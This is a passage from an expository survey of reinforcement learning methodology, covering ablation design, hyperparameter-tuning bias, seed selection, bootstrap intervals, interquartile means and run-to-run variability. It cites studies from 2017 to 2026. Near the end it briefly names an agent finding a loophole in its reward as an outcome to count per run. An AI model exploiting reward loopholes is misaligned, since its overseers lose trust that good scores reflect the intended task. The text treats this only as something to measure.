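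The experiment on policy losses, the formulas that turn advantages into updates, used 2,000 random configurations for each body, and the one on network architecture used 4,000. Each configuration was run with three seeds, producing three agents. An agent's score was its average return over all of training, which favours fast learners, and a configuration's score was the median of its three agents' scores.

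To judge a choice, Andrychowicz and colleagues took all the configurations that shared a value for it and reported the 95th percentile of their scores. On average, the best of 20 random draws falls at about that percentile, so the figure approximates what someone would get by fixing this choice and trying 20 random settings of the others. This avoids averaging over broken configurations, but it assumes light tuning, and a choice that scores best after 20 tries may not score best after a thorough search. In the policy loss experiment on Walker2D, the 95th percentile was 565 and the best configuration scored 1,351, though some of that gap is luck.

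Giving the policy network's last layer smaller initial weights, so that the first actions hardly depend on the observation, raised the Humanoid score by 66%. This was one of the strongest effects, yet papers rarely mention this detail. Choices within the same group also interacted. Going over each batch of data several times was important for good results, but plain policy gradients did poorly, probably because they can't handle reused data.

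This design can't detect interactions between choices in different groups. For instance, the researchers found that normalising the value network's targets was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid but harmful on Walker2D, whereas Engstrom and colleagues had found that a similar technique helped on Walker2D. The researchers suggest that the results may differ because they had switched off value clipping for that experiment. They varied value clipping in a different group, so their data can't test this explanation.

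Penalties on large policy changes and entropy bonuses showed no clear benefit except on HalfCheetah. The researchers again suspect that other components made them redundant, because PPO's clipping may already limit policy changes and careful initialisation may already provide enough exploration. The experiment kept both fixed, so it doesn't show that an entropy bonus would do nothing in a codebase with a different initialisation.

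### What "removed" means

An agent has to explore somehow, so the Rainbow ablation that removed Noisy Nets used ε-greedy exploration instead. It compared two exploration methods and did not measure the value of exploring. Other ablations replaced prioritised replay with uniform sampling and three-step returns with one-step returns. An ablation's result always depends on the replacement, just as the effect of a reward depends on the alternative reward it is compared with. Different replacements could have given a different ranking of Rainbow's components.

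Removing one component can also change another. Rainbow's prioritised replay ranks experiences by the error in the predicted distribution of returns. Without distributional learning, the agent has to rank them by the error in the predicted average return instead, so the reduced agent differs from full Rainbow in two ways. The hyperparameter settings may also suit the full system better than the reduced one, so any drop in performance could be due to tuning rather than the missing component.

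All the studies above trained new agents without the component. Disabling part of a finished agent's network takes much less compute, but it tests whether that agent relies on the part, rather than whether a new agent could learn to do without it. If someone disconnects a trained walker's speed readings and it falls over, the finished network evidently relies on those readings. But a walker trained without them from the start might have learned to move more cautiously and stayed upright.

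A mechanism can also matter during training but have no effect when it is switched off afterwards. An exploration bonus, for example, has no role once training is over, even if the agent would never have found the reward without it. Three of Rainbow's components (double Q-learning, prioritised replay and multi-step learning) affect only how the network learns, so they cannot be disabled in a finished agent. To find out whether a mechanism caused a behaviour to develop, researchers have to train an agent without it.

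To disable part of a network, researchers have to choose a value to replace its output. Setting the output to zero may disrupt the rest of the network if that output was never close to zero during training, and the drop in performance then reflects the unfamiliar input as well as the missing information. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes using the constant that reduces performance least. Some researchers use Shapley values to average a part's effect over many sets of disabled parts, but averaging doesn't correct a bad choice of replacement value.

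### Reading a recent ablation table

*RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model rewrites the code of reinforcement learning algorithms. The system trains agents with each candidate program and keeps the best. It divides an algorithm into five components. The first phase of the search changes one component at a time, and the second changes several together. Most candidates get only a short training run, and a series of filters selects five finalists for full training.

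The researchers removed parts of this search method and ran each version three times per task. The unit of analysis is a complete search, which screens about 230 programs, rather than a single trained agent. The table shows the results for SAC. A score of 1 is roughly the top of each task's range, and the number after ± is the standard deviation across the three searches.

| Task | Full method | Without the division into components | Without the first phase |
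|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah running | 0.685 ± 0.025 | 0.639 ± 0.001 | 0.622 ± 0.018 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.763 ± 0.048 | 0.702 ± 0.083 | 0.694 ± 0.109 |
| Driving | 0.907 ± 0.095 | 0.945 ± 0.017 | 0.954 ± 0.011 |
| Opening a drawer | 0.780 ± 0.027 | 0.763 ± 0.051 | 0.763 ± 0.029 |
| Average | 0.784 | 0.762 | 0.758 |

The full method has the highest average, but it leads one reduced version by only 0.022 and the other by 0.026. Li and colleagues point out that gaps of 0.02 to 0.04 are smaller than several of the standard deviations. Judging from those standard deviations, each lead is about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. By the sample-size formula, confirming a difference of 0.022 would take about 24 searches per arm on every task. The evidence is better for cheetah running, where the gaps are larger than the spread, but on the driving task both reduced versions scored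 higher than the full method.

Across all eight pairs of task and algorithm, the full method leads the version without components by an average of 0.043. Most of that lead comes from LunarLander. With DQN on that task, the full method scored 0.752 and the reduced version 0.465, a gap far larger than the spread. Without LunarLander, the average lead falls to 0.009. None of the five reduced versions differed significantly from the full method in a rank test over the eight pairs. The lowest p-value was 0.195, and the researchers acknowledge that the test had little power.

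The removals also overlap. The first phase selects which component to change next, so it has little use once the method is no longer divided into components. The three versions that tested the filters also dropped the components and the first phase, so each differs from the full method in three ways. One of these versions gave every candidate medium-length training, and a time limit cut short some of its SAC evaluations. Its average of 0.691 is the lowest of all, but the time limit may account for part of the shortfall.

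Li and colleagues openly treat the averages as a sign of direction only, and they defend the claim that the filters save computation at equal quality. To measure the filters' effect on quality, they would need a version that keeps the components and the first phase and changes only how much training each candidate gets.

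## Hyperparameter tuning as a rival explanation

Researchers usually tune a system's hyperparameters with all its components in place. If an ablation keeps those settings, some of the drop in performance attributed to removing a component may come from settings that no longer suit the system.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. The table gives average scores for an algorithm with and without update clipping.

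| | High learning rate | Low learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| With clipping | 100 | 92 |
| Without clipping | 35 | 90 |

The researchers tuned the full algorithm, so they use the high learning rate. Removing the clipping at that rate lowers the score by 65 points. If they also retune the learning rate without clipping, the score drops by only 10.

In general, let f(A, h) be the average score of arm A with settings h, and let h\* be the best settings for the full system. Then

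f(full, h\*) − f(reduced, h\*) = [f(full, h\*) − maxₕ f(reduced, h)] + [maxₕ f(reduced, h) − f(reduced, h\*)].

The first bracket is the loss that remains after re-tuning, and the second is the loss caused by unsuitable settings. The second can't be negative, so apart from noise, keeping the full system's best settings can overstate a component's value but can't understate it. A large loss at the old settings could therefore come from the missing component, the unsuitable settings, or both. If removing a component causes no loss at the old settings, the component is probably dispensable, because re-tuning could only help the reduced system.

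Unsuitable hyperparameters may have caused PPO's collapse with a large policy network in 2017. Engstrom and colleagues did search for new hyperparameters when they removed PPO's clipping.

The opposite error is to tune a new method but run the older one with default settings, so that some of the new method's reported improvement may come from the tuning. Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, describe a case from Atari 100k. The creators of SiMPLe reported that it beat Rainbow after 100,000 actions, but Rainbow's settings came from much longer training. Another group re-tuned Rainbow for the short benchmark and named the result DER. It updated its network after every action instead of every fourth, and counted rewards over ten steps instead of three. DER beat SiMPLe, although it was the same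 algorithm as Rainbow.

A similar reversal appears in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study of offline learning, in which an agent learns only from a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour. The study compared agents trained with several algorithms' original code and published settings with agents tuned on each dataset. Across 49 datasets, an algorithm called IQL overtook another called BCQ after tuning. But most of the tuned agents came from a different codebase, so the tuning may not account for the whole change.

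### Fixed settings, re-tuned arms and whole distributions

Removing a component while keeping the settings fixed shows how that one change affects the system. This is the right test for explaining how a particular training procedure produced a behaviour, but it can't show whether the system needs the component.

To find out whether tuning explains a difference in results, researchers have to re-tune every arm of the experiment. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, recommend giving all methods, including baselines, the same tuning budget and search space. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025) follows the advice on budgets, giving each algorithm 250 trials, each of which tests one combination of settings.

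Giving each algorithm the same number of tuning trials can still favour one of them. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, count 16 hyperparameters in DQN and 25 in Rainbow, so the same budget covers DQN's options more thoroughly. A search range centred on the full system's settings may also exclude the best settings for the reduced system. Omi and colleagues checked for this problem by testing whether the best tenth of each algorithm's trials lay near the edges of the search ranges more often than all its trials did. The median difference across algorithms was only 0.1 percentage points.

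Re-tuning takes a lot of compute but is sometimes feasible. A removal study of six components has seven arms, which take 119 runs at 17 runs per arm. Adding 25 tuning trials per arm, the lower end of the range that Omi and colleagues recommend, brings the total to 294. Re-tuned arms differ in their hyperparameters as well as in the component being tested, so either could explain a difference in behaviour. Running the comparison with and without re-tuning helps to separate the two.

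Researchers can also report how a method performs over the whole range of settings, which shows how much it depends on careful tuning. One way is a budget curve, the expected best score after n random trials. If N settings have scores x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ x_N, the expected best of n random draws is

Σᵢ xᵢ [(i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ].

With n = 1 this is the average performance across settings, and as n grows it approaches the performance of the best one. The 95th percentile that Andrychowicz and colleagues reported is roughly one point on this curve.

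*Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) compares several relatives of SAC at different tuning budgets. On continuous control tasks, SAC-λ-R led at every budget, so its lead there didn't depend on how much tuning each method received. On individual tasks, it never ranked below fourth when each method used its best setting, but it fell to seventh on MountainCar when methods were compared by their average over the middle half of the settings.

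Such curves also depend on the sampled range, since many absurd learning rates would make any method look fragile.

### The best of ten equal settings

Tuning also inflates scores when researchers use the same runs to choose a setting and report its performance. Suppose ten settings are equally good and a researcher tries each with five seeds. The settings' average scores will still differ by chance, and the researcher reports the highest.

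If the averages follow a bell curve, the highest of ten will be, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the true average. The earlier PPO example had an average of 2,201 and a standard error of 323, so the expected inflation is 1.54 × 323, or about 497 points. The tuned method would appear 23% better even though tuning had not improved it. With 100 settings, the inflation would be about 2.5 standard errors.

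Reporting the best score from several hyperparameter settings gives a new method an advantage over a baseline run only at its default setting. Suppose the new method is really no better than the baseline, and the spread between runs is known. A two-sided test at the 5% level should wrongly favour the new method 2.5% of the time. If the new method's score is the best from ten settings, the rate rises to about 14%.

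Tuning both methods equally removes most of the bias from the comparison if their scores vary by similar amounts. If one method's scores vary more, keeping its best result inflates its score more. Engstrom and colleagues kept the best of several learning rates for each of their 16 combinations, which probably inflated all the scores by similar amounts. Even with equal tuning, both methods' scores are still too high. The simplest fix is to train each method's chosen setting again with new seeds and report only those runs.

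### Tuning seeds and test seeds

Eimer and colleagues measured how much performance drops on new seeds. In one experiment, they trained an agent with PPO on Acrobot, where it swings a two-part pendulum up to a target height. The score is the number of steps it takes, up to a limit of 500, so lower is better. They compared random search with DEHB, a method that tries many settings in short runs and continues with the most promising. Each search had a budget of ten full training runs.

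| Seeds used for tuning | Random search, tuning seeds | Random search, new seeds | DEHB, tuning seeds | DEHB, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 137 | 71 | 341 |
| 3 | 88 | 99 | 76 | 381 |
| 5 | 89 | 117 | 79 | 465 |
| 10 | 108 | 100 | 156 | 465 |

The random search results fit the selection bias explanation well. Settings chosen with one tuning seed did much worse on new seeds than on the tuning seed, but this gap disappeared with ten tuning seeds.

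The DEHB results are harder to explain. With five tuning seeds, its chosen settings averaged 79 steps during tuning but 465 on new seeds, which is close to complete failure. Eimer and colleagues treat this as overfitting to the tuning seeds, but some other difference between tuning and testing probably contributed. If a setting works on only one seed in ten, the chance that it works on all five tuning seeds is 1 in 100,000, and a search of this size can't try nearly enough settings to make that likely. There is still a sound case for separate test seeds without these results, but the results don't reliably show how much difference the seeds make.

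Using few tuning seeds can also affect the conclusion of a comparison, because evaluating with many seeds can't correct a poor choice of settings. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes 10,000 simulated experiments in which a researcher tunes on two of six tasks and then evaluates on all six with 250 seeds. The conclusions varied more between experiments when the researcher chose the settings with three seeds than with 100.

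Some researchers now use separate seeds for tuning and evaluation. In one set of experiments, *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) selects the best settings for each environment and then repeats the runs with 20 additional seeds.

### Automated search and hand tuning

Re-tuning every arm is more practical if the search needs few runs. Eimer and colleagues compared automated searches with existing hand-tuned settings on three simulated bodies and three Procgen games, whose levels are randomly generated. Each search had a budget of 16 or 64 runs. The hand-tuned algorithm's creators had used 810 runs for the Procgen games.

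DEHB had a better average rank than the hand-tuned settings on both sets of tasks and with both budgets. Each lead was only about a third of a place, equivalent to ranking one place higher on one of three tasks. This is weak evidence that automated search finds better settings, but it suggests that DEHB can match hand tuning with much less compute.

The choice of search method affected the results. Random search ranked below the hand-tuned settings in all four comparisons, and on the simulated bodies the larger budget led it to overfit to the tuning seeds.

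### Measuring how much a method relies on tuning

Adkins and colleagues proposed a direct measure of sensitivity. They first rescale the scores on each task so that 0 is the 5th percentile of all observed scores and 1 is the 95th. Let Γ(e, h) be an algorithm's average rescaled score on task e with settings h. Its hyperparameter sensitivity is

Φ = meanₑ [maxₕ Γ(e, h)] − maxₕ [meanₑ Γ(e, h)].

The first term is the average score with the best settings for each task, and the second is the average score with the best single setting for all tasks. Suppose setting A scores 1.0 on HalfCheetah and 0.2 on Swimmer, B scores 0.4 and 0.9, and C scores 0.8 and 0.7. Tuning for each task gives (1.0 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95. The best single setting is C, with an average of 0.75, so the sensitivity is 0.95 − 0.75 = 0.20.

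The researchers applied this measure to PPO and six versions of it that normalise observations, advantages or the value network's targets. They tested each algorithm with 625 settings of four hyperparameters on five simulated bodies, running each combination 200 times, for over 4.3 million runs in total. Using 200 runs per combination keeps selection bias small. Even if all 625 settings were equally good, the highest measured average would exceed the true average by only about 0.2 standard deviations.

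No form of normalisation clearly improved tuned performance while lowering sensitivity to hyperparameters. All three ways of normalising advantages raised both tuned performance and sensitivity. This contradicts the common argument that normalisation makes algorithms easier to tune.

Two of the PPO versions divide advantages by the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns. This raised sensitivity by more than it raised the tuned score. Since sensitivity is the tuned score minus the best single-setting score, the single-setting score must have fallen. Researchers running an ablation would therefore conclude that this component helps PPO if they tuned for each task, but that it hurts PPO if they used one setting for all tasks. Adkins and colleagues also found that the ranking of plain PPO and one of these versions changed with the number of hyperparameters tuned for each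 task.

Two algorithms can have the same sensitivity even if one needs a single hyperparameter tuned for each task and the other needs many. Adkins and colleagues therefore also report the minimum number of hyperparameters that need tuning for each task to reach 95% of the fully tuned score. Some versions of PPO levelled off after three, while others kept improving with each additional one.

These results come from five fairly similar tasks. Leaving out any one task changed the values but mostly didn't change where the versions ranked relative to PPO.

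### Do good settings carry over?

Researchers often avoid tuning by borrowing settings from an earlier paper. Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested this practice with about 108,000 runs of DER and DrQ(ε), a version of DQN designed for short training. They varied 12 hyperparameters on 26 Atari games and trained for either 100,000 actions or 40 million frames, with five seeds per setting.

For each hyperparameter, they ranked the candidate values under each condition. They took the gap between each value's best and worst rank, divided it by the largest possible gap, and averaged the results over all the values. A score of 0 means every value kept its rank, and a high score means the hyperparameter probably needs re-tuning.

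Most good settings carried over between the two agents, but most did not carry over from short to long training. Adam's ε, a small constant that mainly prevents division by numbers close to zero, was one of the settings that most needed re-tuning. Settings carried over least well between games. The best batch sizes for Kangaroo were among the worst for Gopher, and vice versa.

The reversals on individual games are more convincing than the scores. All the scores between agents were below 0.5, but this is weak evidence of agreement, because with two agents and five candidate values, unrelated rankings would score 0.4 on average. The two agents are also closely related, which makes agreement more likely. The measure uses the gap between the best and worst ranks, so it rises with the number of conditions. Unrelated rankings across 26 games would score almost 1, so the higher scores between games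 partly reflect the number of games.

If good hyperparameter settings differ between games, tuning on a few games and testing on many can favour whichever method happens to suit the tuning games.

Later work mostly supports the finding that settings don't transfer well between tasks. *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters* (2026) reports high sensitivity on HalfCheetah and stable performance on InvertedPendulum, a simple balancing task. Eimer and colleagues had found that one or two hyperparameters dominated on each task, but not always the same ones. In offline learning, Omi and colleagues found that most algorithms were sensitive mainly to one to three hyperparameters, and that the important ones often differed between datasets. They are more optimistic about defaults and report a way to derive strong ones that transfer across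 datasets, though a default can be a good starting point for every dataset without being the best choice for any of them.

*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) argues that sensitivity to hyperparameters calls any proposed ranking of algorithms into question. It recommends comparing algorithms, where possible, only on environments that weren't used to develop them. That would prevent tuning on the test tasks, but the ranking could still depend on how much tuning each algorithm received.

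### When settings matter more than seeds

With a limited number of runs, researchers have to choose between trying more hyperparameter settings and running the same settings with more seeds. Omi and colleagues studied 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset, and found that scores varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of them, or 83% after they removed outlying settings. Extra seeds therefore can't make up for a search that has tried only a few settings.

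Within the best quarter of settings, however, scores varied about as much between settings as between seeds. Each trial was a single run, so seed luck also contributed to the differences between settings. The top-scoring trial may therefore have ranked first largely by luck. Omi and colleagues instead chose the setting at the 95th percentile and trained it with five seeds.

They also found that a hyperparameter search can produce a good agent before it can reliably rank the algorithms. In continuous control, most of the improvement in the best score came within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking took longer to settle. In tasks with discrete actions, such as Atari games, the ranking settled sooner and the best score kept rising.

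*Beyond Success Rates* (Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer, 2026) measures how many hyperparameter settings work in offline goal-conditioned learning, where an agent learns from recorded data to reach whatever goal it is given. It tests four algorithms, each with the same 64 combinations of learning rate and a setting that controls how strongly the policy favours high-advantage actions. Each combination was run with five seeds. In the table, "near-best" means at least 90% of the algorithm's own best success rate.

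| Algorithm | Medium maze, best success | Medium maze, near-best settings | Moving a cube, best success | Moving a cube, near-best settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRL | 83% | 66% | 28% | 8% |
| QRL | 84% | 59% | 18% | 2% |
| GCIQL | 70% | 3% | 77% | 28% |
| GCIVL | 74% | 3% | 91% | 56% |

The algorithms' best success rates in the maze differ by at most 14 percentage points, but the algorithms differ much more in how easy they are to tune. Only two of the 64 settings were near-best for GCIQL, compared with 42 for CRL. Someone who tried five settings at random would very probably find a near-best one for CRL but neither of the two for GCIQL. On the cube task, GCIQL and GCIVL were the easier pair to tune.

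Seeds made little difference. The average variance between them corresponds to a standard deviation of 5 to 7 percentage points in success rate, depending on the task. Most earlier studies found large seed effects. The fixed dataset is a likely reason for the difference, because agents that learn from the same recorded data can't drift into different experiences as the Breakout agents did.

The experiment's design also kept the seed effect small. Töpperwien and colleagues divided training into four phases and started every run in a new phase from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of one successful agent. In the last phase, runs with the same settings differed only in the order of the data and the goals paired with it. The measured variance therefore excludes differences caused by initial weights and most of training, and five complete runs could differ more. When they trained GCIQL and QRL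 in the medium maze without interruption, QRL still worked over a wider range of settings, so the difference in ease of tuning doesn't depend on the restarts.

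## Interval estimates, robust averages and counts of behaviour, 2021 to 2026

Tuning every arm takes runs that could have gone into extra seeds, so most comparisons still use only a handful of runs per task. Agarwal and colleagues proposed ways to report results from so few runs while showing their uncertainty. Later researchers disagreed about how few runs these methods can work with, and about whether to report an average at all. This matters for attribution because a behaviour that appears in two runs out of ten may not show up in a summary score.

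### What 100 runs showed about papers with five

To find out how much published scores depend on luck, Agarwal and colleagues trained each of five algorithms 100 times on each of the 26 games in the Atari 100k benchmark. They also trained a second version of one algorithm and did extra runs of another, for a total of 18,200 agents and between 2,400 and 3,600 days of GPU time. Each agent's score was its average over 100 test episodes, rescaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is an average human.

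They then drew small random sets of runs from the 100, as if each set were the results of a new paper, and calculated the usual headline figure, the median score across the games. This median varied so much between sets that several published medians, based on 5 to 20 runs, turned out to be far too high or too low. According to the published figures, the algorithm OTR was better than DER, but the larger dataset suggests the opposite.

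To see how many runs a comparison of medians needs, the researchers compared the algorithm SPR with a copy whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage. Confirming a 25% improvement took 25 runs per game, and a 10% improvement took 100. When they left the copy's scores unchanged, two experiments with 100 runs each could still differ by 20%.

The median is also biased in small samples, because noise changes which games fall in the middle and the resulting errors don't cancel out. SPR's expected median with 5 runs differed from its median with 100 runs by 0.03, which is more than a third of its lead over the version of DrQ with standard evaluation settings.

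### Resampling the runs of each task

Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting an interval with every aggregate score. They calculate it with a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the runs of each task separately. For M tasks with N runs each, the steps are:

1. For each task, draw N scores at random from its N observed scores, allowing repeats.
2. Calculate the aggregate score from all M × N redrawn scores.
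3. Repeat this many times (they use 50,000).
4. Report the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the results as the 95% confidence interval.

The same procedure gives an interval for the difference between two algorithms. This is better than checking whether two separate intervals overlap, because they can overlap even when the difference is clear. With five runs per game, the interval for SPR's improvement over DrQ ran from −0.09 to 0.18, so the data were consistent with SPR being either better or worse. SPR's lead over DER was not statistically significant with 5 to 15 runs but became significant with more runs.

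That example also counts against one of the paper's conclusions. On a set of simulated control tasks, the intervals of most algorithms overlapped heavily, so Agarwal and colleagues inferred that many reported improvements were spurious. The overlap shows that the evidence for those improvements was weak, but some may still be real.

Pooling tasks makes the bootstrap more reliable, but with N runs per task, the interval for an average over tasks is still too narrow by a factor of √((N − 1)/N), however many tasks there are. With bell-shaped scores, a nominal 95% interval would contain the true value about 89% of the time with three runs per task, 92% with five and 94% with ten. When Agarwal and colleagues tested their intervals against 200 runs of DER, they found them too narrow with three runs and satisfactory with about ten.

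For the average score on a single game, even 30 runs often gave intervals that were too narrow. An ablation that studies one behaviour on one task has the same limitation, because there are no results from other tasks to pool.

The interval describes only what might happen with new runs on the same tasks. To cover new tasks, a researcher has to resample the tasks as well, which makes the intervals much wider.

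Patterson and colleagues also prefer an interval for the difference and suggest pairing runs by seed to narrow it. The Atari data add to the doubts about pairing. When Agarwal and colleagues ran DER twice with the same 100 seeds, the two sets of scores were only weakly correlated.

### The interquartile mean and its relatives

A single game can dominate an agent's mean score across games. Two of the algorithms that Agarwal and colleagues examined scored more than 50 times the human level on the Atari game James Bond. The median is less sensitive to such extremes, but an agent can score zero on nearly half the games without lowering it.

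The interquartile mean (IQM), a compromise between the mean and the median, pools the scores from all runs and tasks, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. Suppose an agent has two runs on each of four games, with scores of 0 and 0.4; 0.3 and 0.5; 0.7 and 0.9; and 6 and 10. The mean is 2.35, and 85% of it comes from the last game. The IQM drops 0, 0.3, 6 and 10 and averages the other four scores to get 0.625. The IQM is also far steadier than the median in small samples. For SPR, the expected IQM changed by 0.006 between 3 and 100 runs, compared with 0.05 for the expected median.

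Agarwal and colleagues also recommend showing the whole set of scores as a performance profile, which plots the share of runs that score above each threshold τ:

F(τ) = (1/M) Σₘ (1/N) Σₙ 1[xₘₙ > τ]

Here xₘₙ is the score of run n on task m, and the bracket equals 1 if the score exceeds τ and 0 otherwise. In the four-game example, five of the eight scores exceed 0.45, so the profile's height at τ = 0.45 is 62.5%. One extreme run can change the height by at most 1/(MN). Two profiles often cross, which a single average would not show. On the full Atari benchmark, for example, the algorithm IQN had more runs than Rainbow above twice the human score but fewer above some lower thresholds.

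The probability of improvement is the chance that a random run of algorithm X beats a random run of algorithm Y on the same task. To estimate it for one task, a researcher compares every run of X with every run of Y and calculates the share that X wins, counting ties as half. If X scored 5, 7 and 9 and Y scored 4, 6 and 8, X wins six of the nine pairs, or 67%. The overall figure is the average over tasks. If the two algorithms' scores follow equally wide bell curves and X's mean is one standard deviation higher, the probability is 76%.

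On the 16 Procgen games, this measure cast doubt on several published claims. For example, the algorithm UCB-DrAC, which its creators had presented as better than another algorithm, PLR, had only a 40% to 50% chance of beating PLR. But the measure ignores the size of the lead, so an algorithm that always wins by 1% gets the same score as one that always wins by 100%.

### Ten runs or a hundred

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested bootstrap intervals more strictly. They ran eight algorithms on 14 small, classic tasks about 334,000 times each, which gave them nearly exact values for the true averages. From these runs they simulated 1,000 experiments at each of several sample sizes and counted how often the intervals missed the true averages.

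They concluded that researchers shouldn't rely on bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 seeds per algorithm and task. According to the main text, intervals for equally weighted tasks needed more than 100 seeds, but the caption of the relevant graph puts the figure at 50. At 100 seeds, those intervals were still about 0.15 wide, on a scale where most scores lie between 0 and 1. Reliably identifying the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of seeds, unless it dominated the others.

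The gap between ten runs and a hundred comes largely from different standards. Agarwal and colleagues tested the interval for one algorithm at a time, while Jordan and colleagues required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be correct at once. Jordan and colleagues also divided the permitted error by the 112 combinations of algorithm and task. With that correction, each end of an interval depends on the two or three most extreme of 10,000 resamples, and small samples represent extremes badly.

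The two groups also averaged differently. Jordan and colleagues wanted to identify algorithms that work reliably on every task, so they kept the ordinary mean. The IQM discards the runs that would reveal unreliability, although rare bad runs make the ordinary mean harder to estimate.

Neither number carries over directly to an ablation. An experiment with two arms and one measure doesn't need eight intervals to be right at once. But ten runs were enough for Agarwal and colleagues because they had 26 games, and such an experiment usually has fewer.

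Patterson and colleagues trained DQN on a single task, PuddleWorld, where an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding puddles. About 5% of runs went very badly. In a sample of ten runs that happened to contain no bad ones, the bootstrap interval missed the true average. An interval computed with almost no assumptions about the distribution included it, but was so wide that detecting a difference from another algorithm took as many as 1,000 runs, compared with 30 for the bootstrap.

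### Asking why an algorithm works

Jordan and colleagues see a bigger problem than the number of runs, which is that a benchmark can show that an algorithm scored well but not why. They argue that researchers should put more weight on what they call scientific testing, meaning controlled experiments designed to reveal how an algorithm works. One of their examples is the study of action-dependent baselines by Tucker and colleagues. Of the 144 empirical papers they surveyed from the 2022 NeurIPS conference, 91% included benchmark comparisons and 35% included scientific testing.

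In their own demonstration, Jordan and colleagues asked whether exploration methods improve an agent's behaviour everywhere or only in the places it usually visits. They used a small grid divided into four rooms, with a goal worth 5 points ten steps from the start and another worth 10 points 17 steps away. A third of the agent's moves went in a random wrong direction. They ran each method 100 times and compared the expected future reward from each square under the learned policy with the best achievable value.

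Starting episodes in rarely visited squares improved behaviour across the whole grid and worked about as well as starting in squares chosen uniformly at random. None of the methods came close to the best possible values, which might not have been clear from the final scores alone.

This approach suits questions about causes, because it changes one mechanism and measures the behaviour that the mechanism should affect. But it doesn't make the statistics easier. The demonstration used 100 runs per method, which was practical only because the task was tiny, and the result may not hold for agents with neural networks. Jordan and colleagues acknowledge both limits. When a researcher can do only one run, they suggest pausing it, trying each exploration method briefly from the same saved state, and measuring the immediate effect.

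Agarwal and colleagues would keep benchmarks and report the results better, whereas Jordan and colleagues would use benchmarks mainly to check that an idea works outside a controlled setting. Jordan and colleagues' position is stronger for finding out what caused an agent's behaviour, because a precise benchmark score can still be confounded.

### A confidence interval does not measure spread

An interval around an average narrows as runs accumulate, even though the agents vary as much as before. With 10,000 runs, a researcher could know the average almost exactly and still be unable to predict whether the next agent will work. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many papers present such intervals as if they described the variation between runs.

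They trained PPO and SAC 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks and scored each agent by its average return over the whole of training. Some score distributions were roughly bell-shaped, and others were lopsided or had two peaks. Only about 32% of them showed no significant departure from a bell curve in a standard test. An average and a standard deviation therefore often describe the runs badly. T-tests don't necessarily fail on the other two-thirds of tasks, though, because with 100 runs the standard test can also detect departures too small to affect a t-test much.

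A mean and standard deviation can misrepresent results like PPO's on a task called pendulum-swingup, where about 30% of runs failed and scored close to zero. If the other 70% all scored 100, the mean would be 70 and the standard deviation 46. A band of one standard deviation either side of the mean would run from 24 to 116, which excludes every failed run and includes scores that no agent reached.

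Tanaka and Mahmood propose reporting the range that contains the middle 90% of runs, as a percentage of the possible range of scores:

IPR-90 = 100 × (P₉₅ − P₅) / (max − min)

P₅ and P₉₅ are the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs' scores. Max and min are the highest and lowest possible scores on the task or, if these are unknown, the highest and lowest observed. The table shows one of their comparisons. TD-MPC and its successor TD-MPC2 learn a model of the task and use it to plan.

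| Algorithm | Training steps | Median score, 48 tasks | IPR-90, 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10 million | 28.9% | 29.3% |
| SAC | 1 million | 26.4% | 19.9% |
| TD-MPC | 500,000 | 39.8% | 12.0% |
| TD-MPC2 | 500,000 | 40.7% | 18.2% |

The two planning algorithms have almost the same median, but TD-MPC is noticeably more consistent. The ranges cover only 21 of the 48 tasks because Tanaka and Mahmood excluded any task where at least one algorithm's 95th-percentile run scored below 200 out of 1,000. Otherwise, an algorithm that always failed would have looked consistent, which is also why a range is useful only alongside a median.

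A mechanism can also affect the spread of scores between runs more than the typical score. When Tanaka and Mahmood added normalisation inside PPO's networks, the spread narrowed on many tasks. The same change to SAC generally left it unchanged or widened it. An ablation that compared only averages could miss such an effect.

Patterson and colleagues would instead report a tolerance interval, which is designed to contain a chosen share of all future agents with a chosen level of confidence. It takes the range between the observed percentiles and widens it to allow for the small sample. Tanaka and Mahmood consider this too complicated for the purpose and prefer the plain percentiles.

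Tanaka and Mahmood's choice is reasonable with 100 runs but risky with five. On average, the range from the lowest to the highest of five scores contains only 67% of future runs, and the range of ten contains 82%. It takes 46 runs for the observed range to contain 90% of future runs with 95% confidence, whatever the shape of the distribution. Tanaka and Mahmood accept that their method becomes less accurate with few runs, but they still consider it better than a standard deviation.

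A range that isn't corrected for the number of runs can also make two identical experiments look different. Patterson and colleagues repeated a well-known comparison of SAC and DDPG on HalfCheetah. The original graph shaded the area between the lowest and highest of five runs, and the shaded area was wider when they used 30. They matched the original more closely by keeping only the best five of the 30. Much of the difference in width would have appeared whether or not the original team had selected its seeds, because the range of 30 normally distributed scores is typically 1.8 times that of five.

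### Behaviours that a run either has or lacks

Some outcomes don't have a meaningful average, such as whether a walker learns to walk or whether an agent finds a loophole in its reward. If 2 of 10 runs fail and score 0 while the other 8 succeed and score 100, the mean is 80, although no agent scored 80. The IQM leaves out the two lowest and two highest scores, so it is 100 and doesn't reflect the failures.

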